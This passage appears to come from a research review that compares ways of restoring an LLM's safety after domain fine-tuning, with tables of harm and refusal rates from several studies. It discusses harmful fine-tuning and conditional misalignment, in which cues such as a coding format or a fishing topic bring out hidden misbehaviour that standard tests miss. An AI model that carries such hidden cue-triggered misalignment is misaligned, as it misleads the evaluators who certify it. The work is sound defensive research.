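| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 64.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

RESTA worked well on three of the five models, barely changed the Mistral model, and nearly tripled harmful answers from the medical model, which had been fairly safe before. EnchTable made all five safer, but it depends on a well-chosen β. On the Llama code model, it matched the safety of Meta's aligned version only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14.

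A reusable safety update can fail after more intensive fine-tuning. In experiments by Li and colleagues, RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 99% for a Llama model trained on 100 harmful examples, but only from 10% to 15% for one trained on 500 examples from another dataset. EnchTable reached only 16% on the second model. A stronger RESTA setting raised that model's share to 74.4%, but it also cut a harmless dialogue-summary model's score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

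When Li and colleagues put the TRACE adapter into RESTA's formula in place of the usual vector, the best shared setting gave 97.8% safety and a summary score of 46.3%. This suggests that improving the update helps more than tuning its strength. On its own, TRACE kept at least 98.7% of answers safe as customers' training on harmful data grew from 5 to 30 epochs. The researchers did not vary the learning rate in the same way.

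No method here can move a finished update freely between model families. Weight matrices of different sizes cannot be added, and separately trained models rarely combine well even when the sizes match. *SafeGene* (2026) limits its reusable adapter to families with compatible architectures and still recalibrates parts of it on a few examples for each new task. Han and Takahashi reuse a safety direction only among fine-tunes of the same aligned model.

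A new model version raises the same difficulty. If its developer trained it from scratch, an old update will almost certainly be useless. If the new version continued from the old weights, the update might still work, but none of these studies tested that. The safety examples are easier to carry over. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports successfully training patches for older models on safe answers written by a model from a different family, with no measurable loss of performance. A developer should therefore keep the safety data and the training script as well as the update, and train a new update for each new version, which needs its own domain fine-tuning anyway.

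## Which repair restores more safety and keeps more of the domain gains

Researchers usually compare a new repair with no repair or with similar methods. Only a few studies have tested both merging and safety training on the same models. Apart from one test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, those models had about 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Five repairs on four models

Djuhera and colleagues made the most useful comparison when they tested SafeMERGE, their method of merging a safety-trained adapter into selected layers. They fine-tuned four aligned models on GSM8K's school maths problems and, separately, on PubMedQA's biomedical questions. They then compared SafeMERGE with safety mixing (using 2,500 examples), a merge of the whole fine-tune with the aligned model, RESTA's safety vector, and Safe LoRA's projection. SafeMERGE and safety mixing drew on the same public safety dataset, so any gap between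 them mostly reflects the method rather than the data.

The models lost different amounts of safety and gained different amounts of skill, which makes the raw scores hard to compare. Two fractions put them on a common scale:

safety loss recovered = (fine-tuned harm rate − repaired harm rate) / (fine-tuned harm rate − aligned harm rate)

domain gain kept = (repaired score − aligned score) / (fine-tuned score − aligned score)

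For safety mixing, the "repaired" model is the one trained on domain and safety examples together. A repair that returns the harm rate to the aligned model's level recovers 100% of the safety loss, and a repair that lowers it further recovers more than 100%. The table shows both fractions, calculated from the published scores, with harm measured as the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm. Each cell gives the percentage of safety loss recovered, then the percentage of domain gain kept.

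| Model and task | Safety mixing | Whole-model merge | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 89 / 71 | 80 / 69 | 89 / 48 | 77 / 74 | 89 / 91 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 4 / 92 | 59 / 53 | 89 / 11 | 24 / 93 | 59 / 98 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 93 / 81 | 87 / 74 | 96 / 9 | 78 / 92 | 115 / 106 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 96 / 93 | 76 / 68 | 108 / 30 | 56 / 89 | 118 / 105 |
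| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 163 / 122 | 111 / 93 | 92 / 20 | 42 / 136 | 241 / 124 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 173 / 107 | 108 / 82 | 96 / 37 | 83 / 153 | 224 / 112 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 122 / 104 | 56 / 50 | 48 / 8 | 34 / 105 | 152 / 106 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 118 / 107 | 88 / 79 | 75 / 18 | 52 / 105 | 152 / 113 |
| Median | 107 / 98 | 84 / 72 | 90 / 19 | 54 / 99 | 135 / 106 |

Safety mixing kept more of the domain gain than the whole-model merge in all eight cases and recovered more safety in seven. On HEx-PHI, harm rates for the Qwen models were 4 to 9 points lower with mixing than with the merge, but for the Llama models they were about the same.

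RESTA usually recovered most of the lost safety but erased most of the domain gain. Safe LoRA typically recovered only about half of the lost safety, but it kept nearly all of the domain gain and produced the best task scores of any method on Qwen-2.

SafeMERGE did best overall. It gave fewer harmful answers on DirectHarm than mixing in seven of eight cases and tied in the other, and its task score was higher in all eight. The task margins are only 0.2 to 1.1 points. GSM8K's test has 1,319 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the maths results are too close to show that SafeMERGE preserves skill better than mixing. The safety margins are larger, at 2 to 6 points in the seven cases where the methods differed.

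### Two contrasting cases

Llama-2 on PubMedQA is the strongest case for merging over mixing. Fine-tuning raised the task score by 17.4 points, from 55.2% to 72.6%, and the harm rate by 7.5 points, from 5.0% to 12.5%.

- **Whole-model merge:** the score was 64.5% and the harm rate 8.1%. It kept (64.5 − 55.2) / 17.4 = 53% of the gain and recovered (12.5 − 8.1) / 7.5 = 59% of the loss.
- **Safety mixing:** the score was 71.2% and the harm rate 12.2%. It kept (71.2 − 55.2) / 17.4 = 92% of the gain and recovered (12.5 − 12.2) / 7.5 = 4% of the loss.

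With these two results, a developer would have to choose between a model that had lost nearly half of its new skill and one that was no safer than before. SafeMERGE matched the whole-model merge on safety and kept 98% of the domain gain.

The comparison is reversed on Qwen-2.5 with GSM8K. Fine-tuning raised the score by 22.4 points, from 54.6% to 77.0%, and the harm rate by 7.9 points, from 14.2% to 22.1%.

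- **Whole-model merge:** the score was 65.7% and the harm rate 17.7%. It kept (65.7 − 54.6) / 22.4 = 50% of the gain and recovered (22.1 − 17.7) / 7.9 = 56% of the loss.
- **Safety mixing:** the score was 77.8% and the harm rate 12.5%. It kept (77.8 − 54.6) / 22.4 = 104% of the gain and recovered (22.1 − 12.5) / 7.9 = 122% of the loss.

In both cases, merging lost about half of the domain gains and restored a little over half of the lost safety. Mixing in safety examples was far less predictable. Its failure on Llama-2 can't be due only to the small share of safety examples in the PubMedQA run, because the same share recovered 96% of the lost safety on Llama-3.1.

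These percentages are also imprecise. DirectHarm has 400 requests, so fine-tuning on PubMedQA added only about 30 harmful answers for Llama-2. A harm rate near 12% on 400 requests has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap between mixing and merging is roughly two standard errors. A second safety classifier, ShieldGemma, gave almost the same rates, 11.8% for mixing and 7.8% for merging, so the choice of classifier does not explain the gap. A small safety loss also inflates the recovery percentage. Qwen-2's recovery on GSM8K is 241% because fine-tuning raised its harm rate by only 7.1 points and SafeMERGE then cut it by 17.1.

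### The whole-model merge may be a weak baseline

The results for the whole-model merge are hard to reconcile with those of Farn and colleagues, whose merged models often scored higher on the domain task than the fine-tunes did. One reason may be the formula. Djuhera and colleagues cite Farn and colleagues for the method, but write it as

θ_merged = θ_fine-tuned + 0.5 θ_aligned

Since the fine-tuned weights equal θ_aligned + Δθ, the formula taken literally gives 1.5 θ_aligned + Δθ, which increases the aligned weights by half and keeps the fine-tuning update at full size. Farn and colleagues instead computed θ_aligned + λΔθ, which leaves the aligned weights unchanged and shrinks the update.

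Applying the formula literally would probably damage a model badly, but the merged models scored within about a point of the aligned models on IFEval and MMLU. The software probably computed something closer to an average. It could plausibly have divided the formula by 1.5, which gives a merge weight of two thirds, or taken an equal average, which gives one half. The results depend on which of these weights it used.

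The choice of merge weight matters too. Djuhera and colleagues settled on one weight, while Farn and colleagues chose one for each combination of model and task. With weights chosen for each combination, Qwen2.5-7B kept 102% of its gain on a different reasoning test and recovered 63% of its HEx-PHI loss. The medical Llama-3 model kept 106% of its gain and recovered 92% of its loss. The whole-model column in the table therefore probably understates how much skill a carefully tuned average can keep. It may not understate safety by much, because Farn and colleagues' weights recovered only part of the loss on Qwen.

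RESTA may also have been poorly tested. Its original training data were unavailable, so Djuhera and colleagues built the harmful copies from two other datasets. Their RESTA models kept between 8% and 48% of the domain gain, while the worst LoRA result that Bhardwaj and colleagues published for their own vector was about 71%. Both the new data and the coefficient could have contributed to this gap.

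The MMLU scores in the SafeMERGE results reveal little about whether the repairs harmed Llama-2's general knowledge. The model scored about 23% before and after every repair, although Zhang and colleagues measured 45.8% for the same aligned model. Guessing scores 25%, so the test could not detect a loss of knowledge in a model that already scored so low.

### Three telecommunications tasks

Mixing also beat the whole-model merge on three more datasets, all about telecommunications. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, mixing had the higher task score every time and fewer harmful answers on DirectHarm in 11. It kept 93% to 101% of the domain gain, while the merge kept 35% to 76%. SafeMERGE was safer than mixing in all 12 combinations but had the higher task score in only eight, so the two were again about equal at preserving skill.

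Djuhera and colleagues mixed only ten safety examples into a dataset of questions on technical standards. This cut harmful answers from 17.5% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1 and from 26.6% to 14.8% for Qwen-2, both below the aligned models' rates. By contrast, mixing 100 examples into PubMedQA had made Llama-2 less safe. Training made five passes over the standards dataset, which was presumably much smaller than PubMedQA. The number of safety examples predicted the harm rate well on GSM8K and PubMedQA, but their share of the data, or how often training repeats them, probably also matters.

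### An earlier study that favoured merging

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), a few months before SafeMERGE appeared. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model that its developer, Cohere, had not optimised for safety. They trained one copy on general instructions and another on safety examples, then merged the two. For comparison, they trained a single model on a mixture with about 15% safety data. They ran the comparison twice, once with training that imitates good answers and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

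The table gives the reduction in harmful answers relative to the original Aya 23, and the share of everyday prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to the original's. Both are averages over six languages, in percent.

| Model | Imitation: harm reduction | Imitation: win rate | DPO: harm reduction | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% safety mix | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
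| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

The paper's headline gains, 10% on safety and 8% on general performance, came from different merges. The safety gain came from a TIES merge of DPO-trained models, which lowered the win rate by 7.4 points. The general performance gain, measured by win rate, came from a linear merge of imitation-trained models, which was less safe than the mixture. Only SLERP beat the mixture on both measures under both kinds of training, and its safety advantage was 1.6 points with imitation and 3.1 with DPO.

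Even that small advantage depends on which languages are included. With imitation training, SLERP reduced harm more than the mixture did in Hindi (65.1% against 47.3%) and French, but less in English, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. In English, the mixture reduced harm by 69.1%, more than any of the four merges, so a developer of an English-language model would have had good reason to prefer mixing.

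The DPO results also give reason to doubt that the general test can show whether a merge preserves a specialised skill such as reading contracts. The model trained on safety data alone beat the mixture on both measures, including the win rate on everyday prompts, even though it had seen no general instructions during that stage. The linear merge is hard to judge because its safety results differ between experiments. Aakanksha and colleagues report that it was less safe than the mixture in their main results, but safer in a separate experiment that varied the weight on the safety model, even with a weight as low as 0.3.

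The study also differs from the situation most domain developers face, because Aya 23 had little safety training to lose and both approaches had to teach safety for the first time. The merged models also combined two separately trained skills, which makes them closer to SafeMERGE than to averaging a fine-tune with its aligned original. The most relevant result for a repair comes from combining the two approaches. Merging first and then training the merged model with DPO reduced harm by 61.2%, while applying DPO to each model before merging reduced it by 57.8%. Merging first gave a lower win rate, at 74.0% compared with 78.0%.

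### One-example re-tuning in its authors' tests

Neither of these comparisons includes brief safety re-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues compared their one-example version of re-tuning with seven other defences, using Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned to write SQL queries. ASR is measured on HEx-PHI. The SQL score measures word overlap with a reference query, and the MT-Bench score is out of 10.

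| Defence | What it does | ASR | SQL | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.81 | 7.16 |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.78 | 7.15 |
| Vaccine | Hardens the model before fine-tuning | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.10 | 7.08 |
| Lisa | Adds safety data during fine-tuning | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.58 | 6.80 |
| Antidote | Prunes weights judged harmful | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.13 | 6.91 |
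| BackdoorAlign | Adds safety examples with a hidden trigger | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.19 | 6.82 |
| ConstrainedSFT | Limits changes to the opening tokens | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.26 | 7.12 |
| DirectionAlign | Resets some weights to the aligned model's | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.94 | 7.05 |
| STAR-DSS | Adjusts the training signal token by token | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.70 | 7.15 |
| One-example re-tuning | Trains the finished model on one refusal | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.76 | 7.16 |

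One-example re-tuning recovered all the lost safety and kept the whole domain gain, although STAR-DSS came so close that the difference means little. The comparison doesn't include plain averaging, RESTA, Safe LoRA or SafeMERGE. The closest method to a merge is DirectionAlign, which copies part of the aligned model back into the fine-tune. It recovered (15.4 − 2.1) / 15.4 = 86% of the safety loss and kept (96.8 − 14.9) / (99.4 − 14.9) = 97% of the gain. The two methods that add safety data during fine-tuning, Lisa and BackdoorAlign, recovered 22% and 55% of the loss, and each kept less of the gain. Safety data therefore don't guarantee a better repair than copying back aligned weights, and the way a method uses the data matters a great deal.

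Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public, so outside developers cannot merge it. BackdoorAlign lowered its ASR from 12.4% to 3.9%, while re-tuning on ten examples lowered it to zero. The model's SQL score was also slightly lower after BackdoorAlign (98.4) than after re-tuning (99.8).

### The same method in another group's tests

Li and colleagues found one-example re-tuning, one of their baselines, much less effective than TRACE, their reusable safety adapter. In the tests that measured both safety and task performance on the same model, they fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on a useful task mixed with harmful examples. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongReject, followed by the task score, also in percent.

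| Repair | Llama, dialogue | Llama, SQL | Llama, maths | Qwen, dialogue | Qwen, SQL | Qwen, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 47 | 20 / 76 | 12 / 40 | 2 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 1 / 59 |
| One-example re-tuning | 47 / 47 | 35 / 75 | 33 / 40 | 24 / 49 | 7 / 77 | 40 / 58 |
| RESTA | 13 / 48 | 21 / 76 | 21 / 43 | 30 / 49 | 4 / 78 | 50 / 63 |
| EnchTable | 14 / 48 | 21 / 77 | 22 / 43 | 24 / 50 | 5 / 78 | 44 / 64 |
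| Safe LoRA | 83 / 8 | 93 / 49 | 92 / 33 | 86 / 50 | 68 / 90 | 99 / 67 |
| Safe Delta | 98 / 37 | 98 / 69 | 98 / 2 | 100 / 44 | 100 / 61 | 100 / 78 |
| TRACE | 100 / 47 | 98 / 77 | 100 / 40 | 98 / 50 | 94 / 78 | 100 / 57 |

Re-tuning on one example left the task scores almost unchanged but never brought safe answers above 47%. RESTA and EnchTable, which add a safety vector, had the same problem. Safe LoRA and Safe Delta, both projection methods, restored much more safety, but on Llama they often destroyed the domain skill. Safe LoRA cut the dialogue score from 47% to 8%, and Safe Delta the maths score from 40% to 2%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on harmful and useful data together changes the weights more, so Safe Delta suppresses more of the update, including the useful part.

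Safe LoRA did much better on Qwen, where it made 68% to 99% of answers safe without lowering any task score. It beat one-example re-tuning on both safety and task scores in all three tasks. Whether projection or re-tuning worked better therefore depended heavily on the model.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed re-tuning on a single safety example, got much better results with it than Li and colleagues did. After training Llama-3.1-8B on SQL data mixed with 500 harmful examples, Zhang and colleagues reduced its attack success rate to zero with one example. Li and colleagues ran a very similar test and got only 35% safe answers. When they trained Llama on harmful data alone, the single example restored safe answers to 100% after 100 harmful examples from one dataset, 67% after 500 from another and 13% after 1,000 from a third. Zhang and colleagues found that the repair worked on Llama even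 after 1,000. The two groups used different harmful data, test prompts and judges, and nobody has isolated the cause of the disagreement. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, which used Qwen, the share of safe answers after re-tuning also fell from 36% to 23% when harmful training was extended from five passes to 30.

The groups also disagree about whether re-tuning reduces domain skill. Li and colleagues found that it cut the score of a Llama model trained only on harmless SQL data from 81% to 19%, but this was only one of their six harmless fine-tunes, and the other five changed by no more than about a point. Zhang and colleagues saw no change, with a score of 98.3 before and after. Their score measured word overlap, while Li and colleagues compared the structure of the queries. A query can share nearly all its words with the right answer and still be wrong, so the stricter structural test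 may have detected damage that the other missed.

These task scores are also hard to interpret because the fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at maths. After Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K alone, it scored 55%. The aligned model scored 73.8% in tests by Djuhera and colleagues and 76.7% in tests by Zhang and colleagues, though the prompts differed. If the fine-tuning did lower the score, there was no domain gain to keep, and a repair that left the score at 55% preserved the damage. Safe Delta raised it to 71%, probably by undoing part of the fine-tuning.

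Finally, the comparison was uneven because TRACE used 10,000 examples and re-tuning used one. Every safety test also followed training on harmful data. The results are therefore a serious warning to a company that fine-tunes models on customers' uploads, but they don't show that one-example re-tuning fails after ordinary domain training.

### Mild and severe drift

The damage that Li and colleagues repaired was severe and deliberate. Seth and colleagues measured repairs after harmless fine-tuning that had done very different amounts of damage. Their comparison covers three methods:

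- **Task arithmetic** adds a safety vector to the finished fine-tune. The vector comes from further safety training of the aligned model, so this is a hybrid like RESTA and not an average with the original.
- **Gradient surgery**, in a version called SafeGrad, repeats the domain fine-tuning from the aligned model and removes the parts of each update that conflict with safety.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** trains the finished fine-tune to make harmful answers less probable.

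The table gives the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests.

| Model and domain | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | Gradient surgery | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

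Weight arithmetic had the highest refusal rate after maths training, which had barely weakened the model's safety, and the lowest in the other three cases. It still raised the refusal rate of the 3-billion-parameter code model by 54 points, recovering 84% of the loss. But when the drift was large, it never restored the refusal rate to the aligned model's level, while both training methods exceeded that level every time.

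Part of the explanation is that gradient surgery starts from the aligned model and never has to undo the drift, an advantage that grows with the damage. NPO lacked this advantage and still did best on both code models, so training on harmful examples probably also adapts to the damage better than a fixed vector does.

The lead under mild drift is weak evidence for merging, because it is a three-point gap in one case from one run, and Seth and colleagues warn against ranking methods on small differences. The refusal average also covers only harmful requests, so some of the highest figures, such as NPO's 99.1%, could reflect a good deal of indiscriminate refusal.

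Gradient surgery avoided the worst version of that problem, judging by its capability scores. It scored 8.9 points higher than the unrepaired fine-tunes on maths and 10.1 points higher on professional law questions. SCRUB, another repair in the library, reduced the maths score to zero, which refusal rates alone would not have revealed.

Developers would not normally start with either training method in the table. Gradient surgery alters the updates during training instead of just adding safety examples, and NPO teaches the model to avoid harmful answers without showing it safe ones. The table also shows only the best method of each type. Several other forms of constrained training, including Lisa, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between model families, where refusal rates stayed at or below 22%. Lisa also did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

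Seth and colleagues tested SafeMERGE on their Llama-3.2-3B medical fine-tune, in a rare outside check of the method. They compared it only with other methods that edit weights, and they calibrated each repair separately.

| Repair | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
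| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMERGE was again the best of the merging methods, and it did not harm the model's medical knowledge. But it recovered only 49% of the lost safety on HarmBench and 72% on AdvBench, whereas its developers reported more than full recovery for Llama-3.1 and Qwen. The strength of the edit mattered more than the choice of method. Task arithmetic at full strength, instead of 0.2, cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

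### Which conclusions survive

Almost every study here found that its authors' own method was the best, as we would expect if researchers tune their own method more carefully than the others. The SafeMERGE comparison is better than most because Djuhera and colleagues also searched for good settings for the competing methods. However, they tried safety mixing with only four dataset sizes, and safety was generally still improving at the largest. The margins by which the winning methods lead are therefore less trustworthy than patterns that recur across research groups or that do not favour the authors' own method.

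Safety data can make a model safer than the aligned original, while averaging with the original rarely does. Mixing in safety data did so in all four Qwen cases on GSM8K and PubMedQA, in a paper that proposed a competing method. One-example re-tuning did so on Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen, in tests by the researchers who proposed it. In the main comparison, the whole-model merge did so only on Qwen-2, by less than one point.

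We can also be reasonably confident that mixing preserves domain skill. Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset that Djuhera and colleagues tested, the mixed models kept at least 71% of the domain gain and usually more than 90%. The evidence that merging preserves less is weaker because it comes from one doubtful implementation, and Farn and colleagues got much better results by tuning the merge weight. The Llama-2 results on PubMedQA show that mixing can fail to restore safety where merging partly succeeds.

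SafeMERGE's advantage over mixing is promising but unconfirmed. Under two judges, it was at least as safe as mixing in every combination, and it was not meaningfully worse at the task. But the only outside test did not include mixing, and SafeMERGE restored much less safety there.

In the results on severe drift, a repair of fixed size becomes inadequate as the damage grows. Li and colleagues saw this with safety vectors and, less consistently, with one-example re-tuning, and Seth and colleagues saw it with task arithmetic. With either kind of repair, a developer facing a large loss of safety should therefore expect to need a stronger one than the published defaults, and should measure the domain score again after strengthening it.

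None of these studies used the same judge to compare three methods on models fine-tuned on harmless domain data: averaging with a properly tuned merge weight, safety mixing, and brief re-tuning. That comparison would help most developers.

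## What standard refusal tests miss after each repair

Studies comparing merging with safety training measure safety almost entirely with fixed lists of plainly worded harmful requests. Users of a repaired model will also write requests in the style of its field, and some will keep trying after a refusal. Far fewer studies have tested repaired models under these conditions, and their results are less reassuring.

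### When refusal tests disagree

Standard tests can give conflicting results even for one model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data, and the resulting model refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. Its average over seven test sets was 56.5%, which describes neither result well.

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. A trained classifier judged the HarmBench answers, while for AdvBench the researchers checked whether each answer began with a stock refusal phrase. That check can miss refusals from a model that has learned to answer like a doctor. But the gap was reversed for the medical version of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which had more refusals on AdvBench than on HarmBench, so a developer can't assume that one of these tests is always stricter.

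Results also depend on which requests a test includes. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's school maths problems. With the same GPT-4 judge, ASR was 0.26% on AdvBench and 11.0% on DirectHarm. They had built DirectHarm from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail, so a higher ASR there is unsurprising. But a developer who ran only AdvBench would have concluded that the maths training did no harm. Differences between topics can be even larger. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Gemma 3 complied with 44% of requests overall, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance.

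The text around a request can also change the result. Developers usually wrap each user's message in a prompt template, which may include standing instructions. Lyu and colleagues trained one version of the maths model with the template from the Alpaca project. Its ASR on DirectHarm was 46.4% with that template and 8.1% with a plain chat template. A test that uses a different template from the deployed model can therefore miss most of the damage that users would encounter.

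These disagreements can change whether a repair appears to improve safety. When Seth and colleagues applied RESTA's safety vector to the 3-billion-parameter medical model, refusals rose by 2.5 points on HarmBench but fell by 5 points on AdvBench.

### A lending model that passed the general test

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. They tested it on general harmful requests and on adversarial prompts about fair lending, and checked whether its answers used protected attributes such as sex or religion to justify decisions. They then repaired the model by arithmetic on its weights, and later added steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs.

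| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Answers with biased justifications | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Weights repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on the general test by 4 points, and the repair raised it by more than that. Anyone looking only at that score would have approved the repaired model, but it still gave biased justifications in more than nine out of ten answers. The repair reversed only about a seventh of the increase in bias.

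The fair-lending test probably had only 24 prompts, since every percentage in those two columns is a multiple of one twenty-fourth. If so, fine-tuning removed two refusals and the repair restored one, which is too few to support any conclusion about refusals. The rise in biased answers, from 16 to 23 out of 24, is firmer evidence of damage.

The aligned model already gave biased justifications in two thirds of its answers on this task, so averaging with it was very unlikely to produce a model that made fair lending decisions. A safety vector is similarly limited by the data used to make it. The SafeTune library builds its vector by training on a general dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, which probably contains little about lending.

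Steering brought fair-lending refusals back to the aligned model's level, but bias stayed well above that model's level. The library's diagnosis pointed to the later layers, but strong steering there severely damaged the model's usefulness, and a gentler change to early layers worked better. Seth and colleagues also filtered the model's outputs but did not measure the filter's contribution separately.

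This case favours safety data in principle, since a developer can write examples about the missing subject, but nobody tried that here. Ordinary refusals would have been the wrong examples for most loan applications, because a lender needs the model to decide each one without considering the applicant's religion. The training answers would have to show fair decisions.

Domain-specific safety tests exist, but none of the head-to-head comparisons of merging and safety data used them. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses MedSafetyBench, which draws on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, and the law and finance parts of two other collections, GUARDSET-X and TRIDENT. Both also check whether a model still answers harmless requests. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models on three-turn medical conversations in Japanese. A medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50 for safety, against 5.60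 for the original, and a fine-tune of Qwen3-32B scored 4.85, against 6.40. The larger model lost more, so its size alone did not protect it. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), general alignment, medical fine-tuning and separate guardrail models each failed in different ways on high-risk medical questions.

### Harmful requests that look like the domain data

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test of safety mixing on unusual inputs. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and 2,483 safety examples released by Bianchi and colleagues. Most of these examples are short, direct commands, like the requests in AdvBench and DirectHarm. Lyu and colleagues then tested the model on 100 harmful requests they had written to resemble school maths problems. The table gives ASR when training and testing used the same prompt template.

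| Prompt template | DirectHarm: maths and safety data | Maths-style: aligned model | Maths-style: maths data only | Maths-style: maths and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.25% | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca | 1.25% | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| Llama 2 safety instructions | 2.5% | 0% | 38% | 12% |

Safety mixing almost eliminated harmful answers on DirectHarm, and the attack success rate on AdvBench was zero. On the maths-style requests, it recovered only 44% to 76% of the lost safety. The experiment was limited to a single run on one older model, and all 100 requests were variations on the same harmful task. Still, the domain data were entirely harmless, so the result applies to ordinary developers.

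Lyu and colleagues also found an easy partial remedy, leaving safety instructions out of the training template and adding them at deployment. For the model trained with the plain chat template, this lowered ASR on the maths-style requests to 4% with safety examples and 5% without them. Without safety examples, it also lowered maths accuracy from 33.4% to 30.0%, still well above the aligned model's 20.3%. A developer can combine this step with either repair.

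No published study seems to have given a merged model the same kind of requests. In theory, averaging has one advantage here, because it shrinks the whole fine-tuning update and doesn't depend on the wording of a set of safety examples. But one merge weight may not suit every input. In the earlier invented example, the aligned model favoured a refusing first token by 4 units of log-probability, and a merge at λ = 0.6 restored the refusal after a shift of 5 units. If the shift is 8 units on a request that resembles the domain data, the same merge leaves a shift of 4.8 units, which is more than 4, so the model complies. Restoring that refusal would take a λ below 0.5, which a developer who chose λ with a standard test would not know.

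### When the training data contain bad examples

Real domain data are often less clean than school maths problems. Code collections contain insecure programs, and loan records may include biased decisions. Training on a narrow kind of bad example can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

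Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common remedies remove this behaviour or only hide it. Most of their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are almost certainly far larger than the models in most research on repairs. To test dilution, they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They ran this set both in plain form and with instructions to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data.

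On the plain questions, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When the questions used the coding format, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% after training on 90%. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a cue from the training data.

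The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary questions showed no misalignment, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, matched the original model's. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

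Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, misaligned answers had nearly disappeared on the plain questions. With the coding format, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and most of these came from two of the eight questions. Later training on Alpaca instructions instead gave consistent results.

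In the dilution experiments, one ordinary example for every nine bad ones was enough to make a model look safe on the standard questions. Developers who mix in safety data often add a similar or smaller share, so if their domain data contain a consistent kind of bad example, the finished model could pass its safety test and still misbehave in the setting where people use it. The comparison isn't exact, because the conversations added in the experiments were helpful answers to ordinary questions. Explicit refusals of harmful requests might work better, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test them.

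Later training left much less misbehaviour than dilution did, which is encouraging for brief safety re-tuning. But it used 10,000 examples, far more than most re-tuning methods, one of which uses a single example. Training on a single refusal would probably do little to prevent insecure code or a poisonous recipe, because the model produced these in response to harmless requests.

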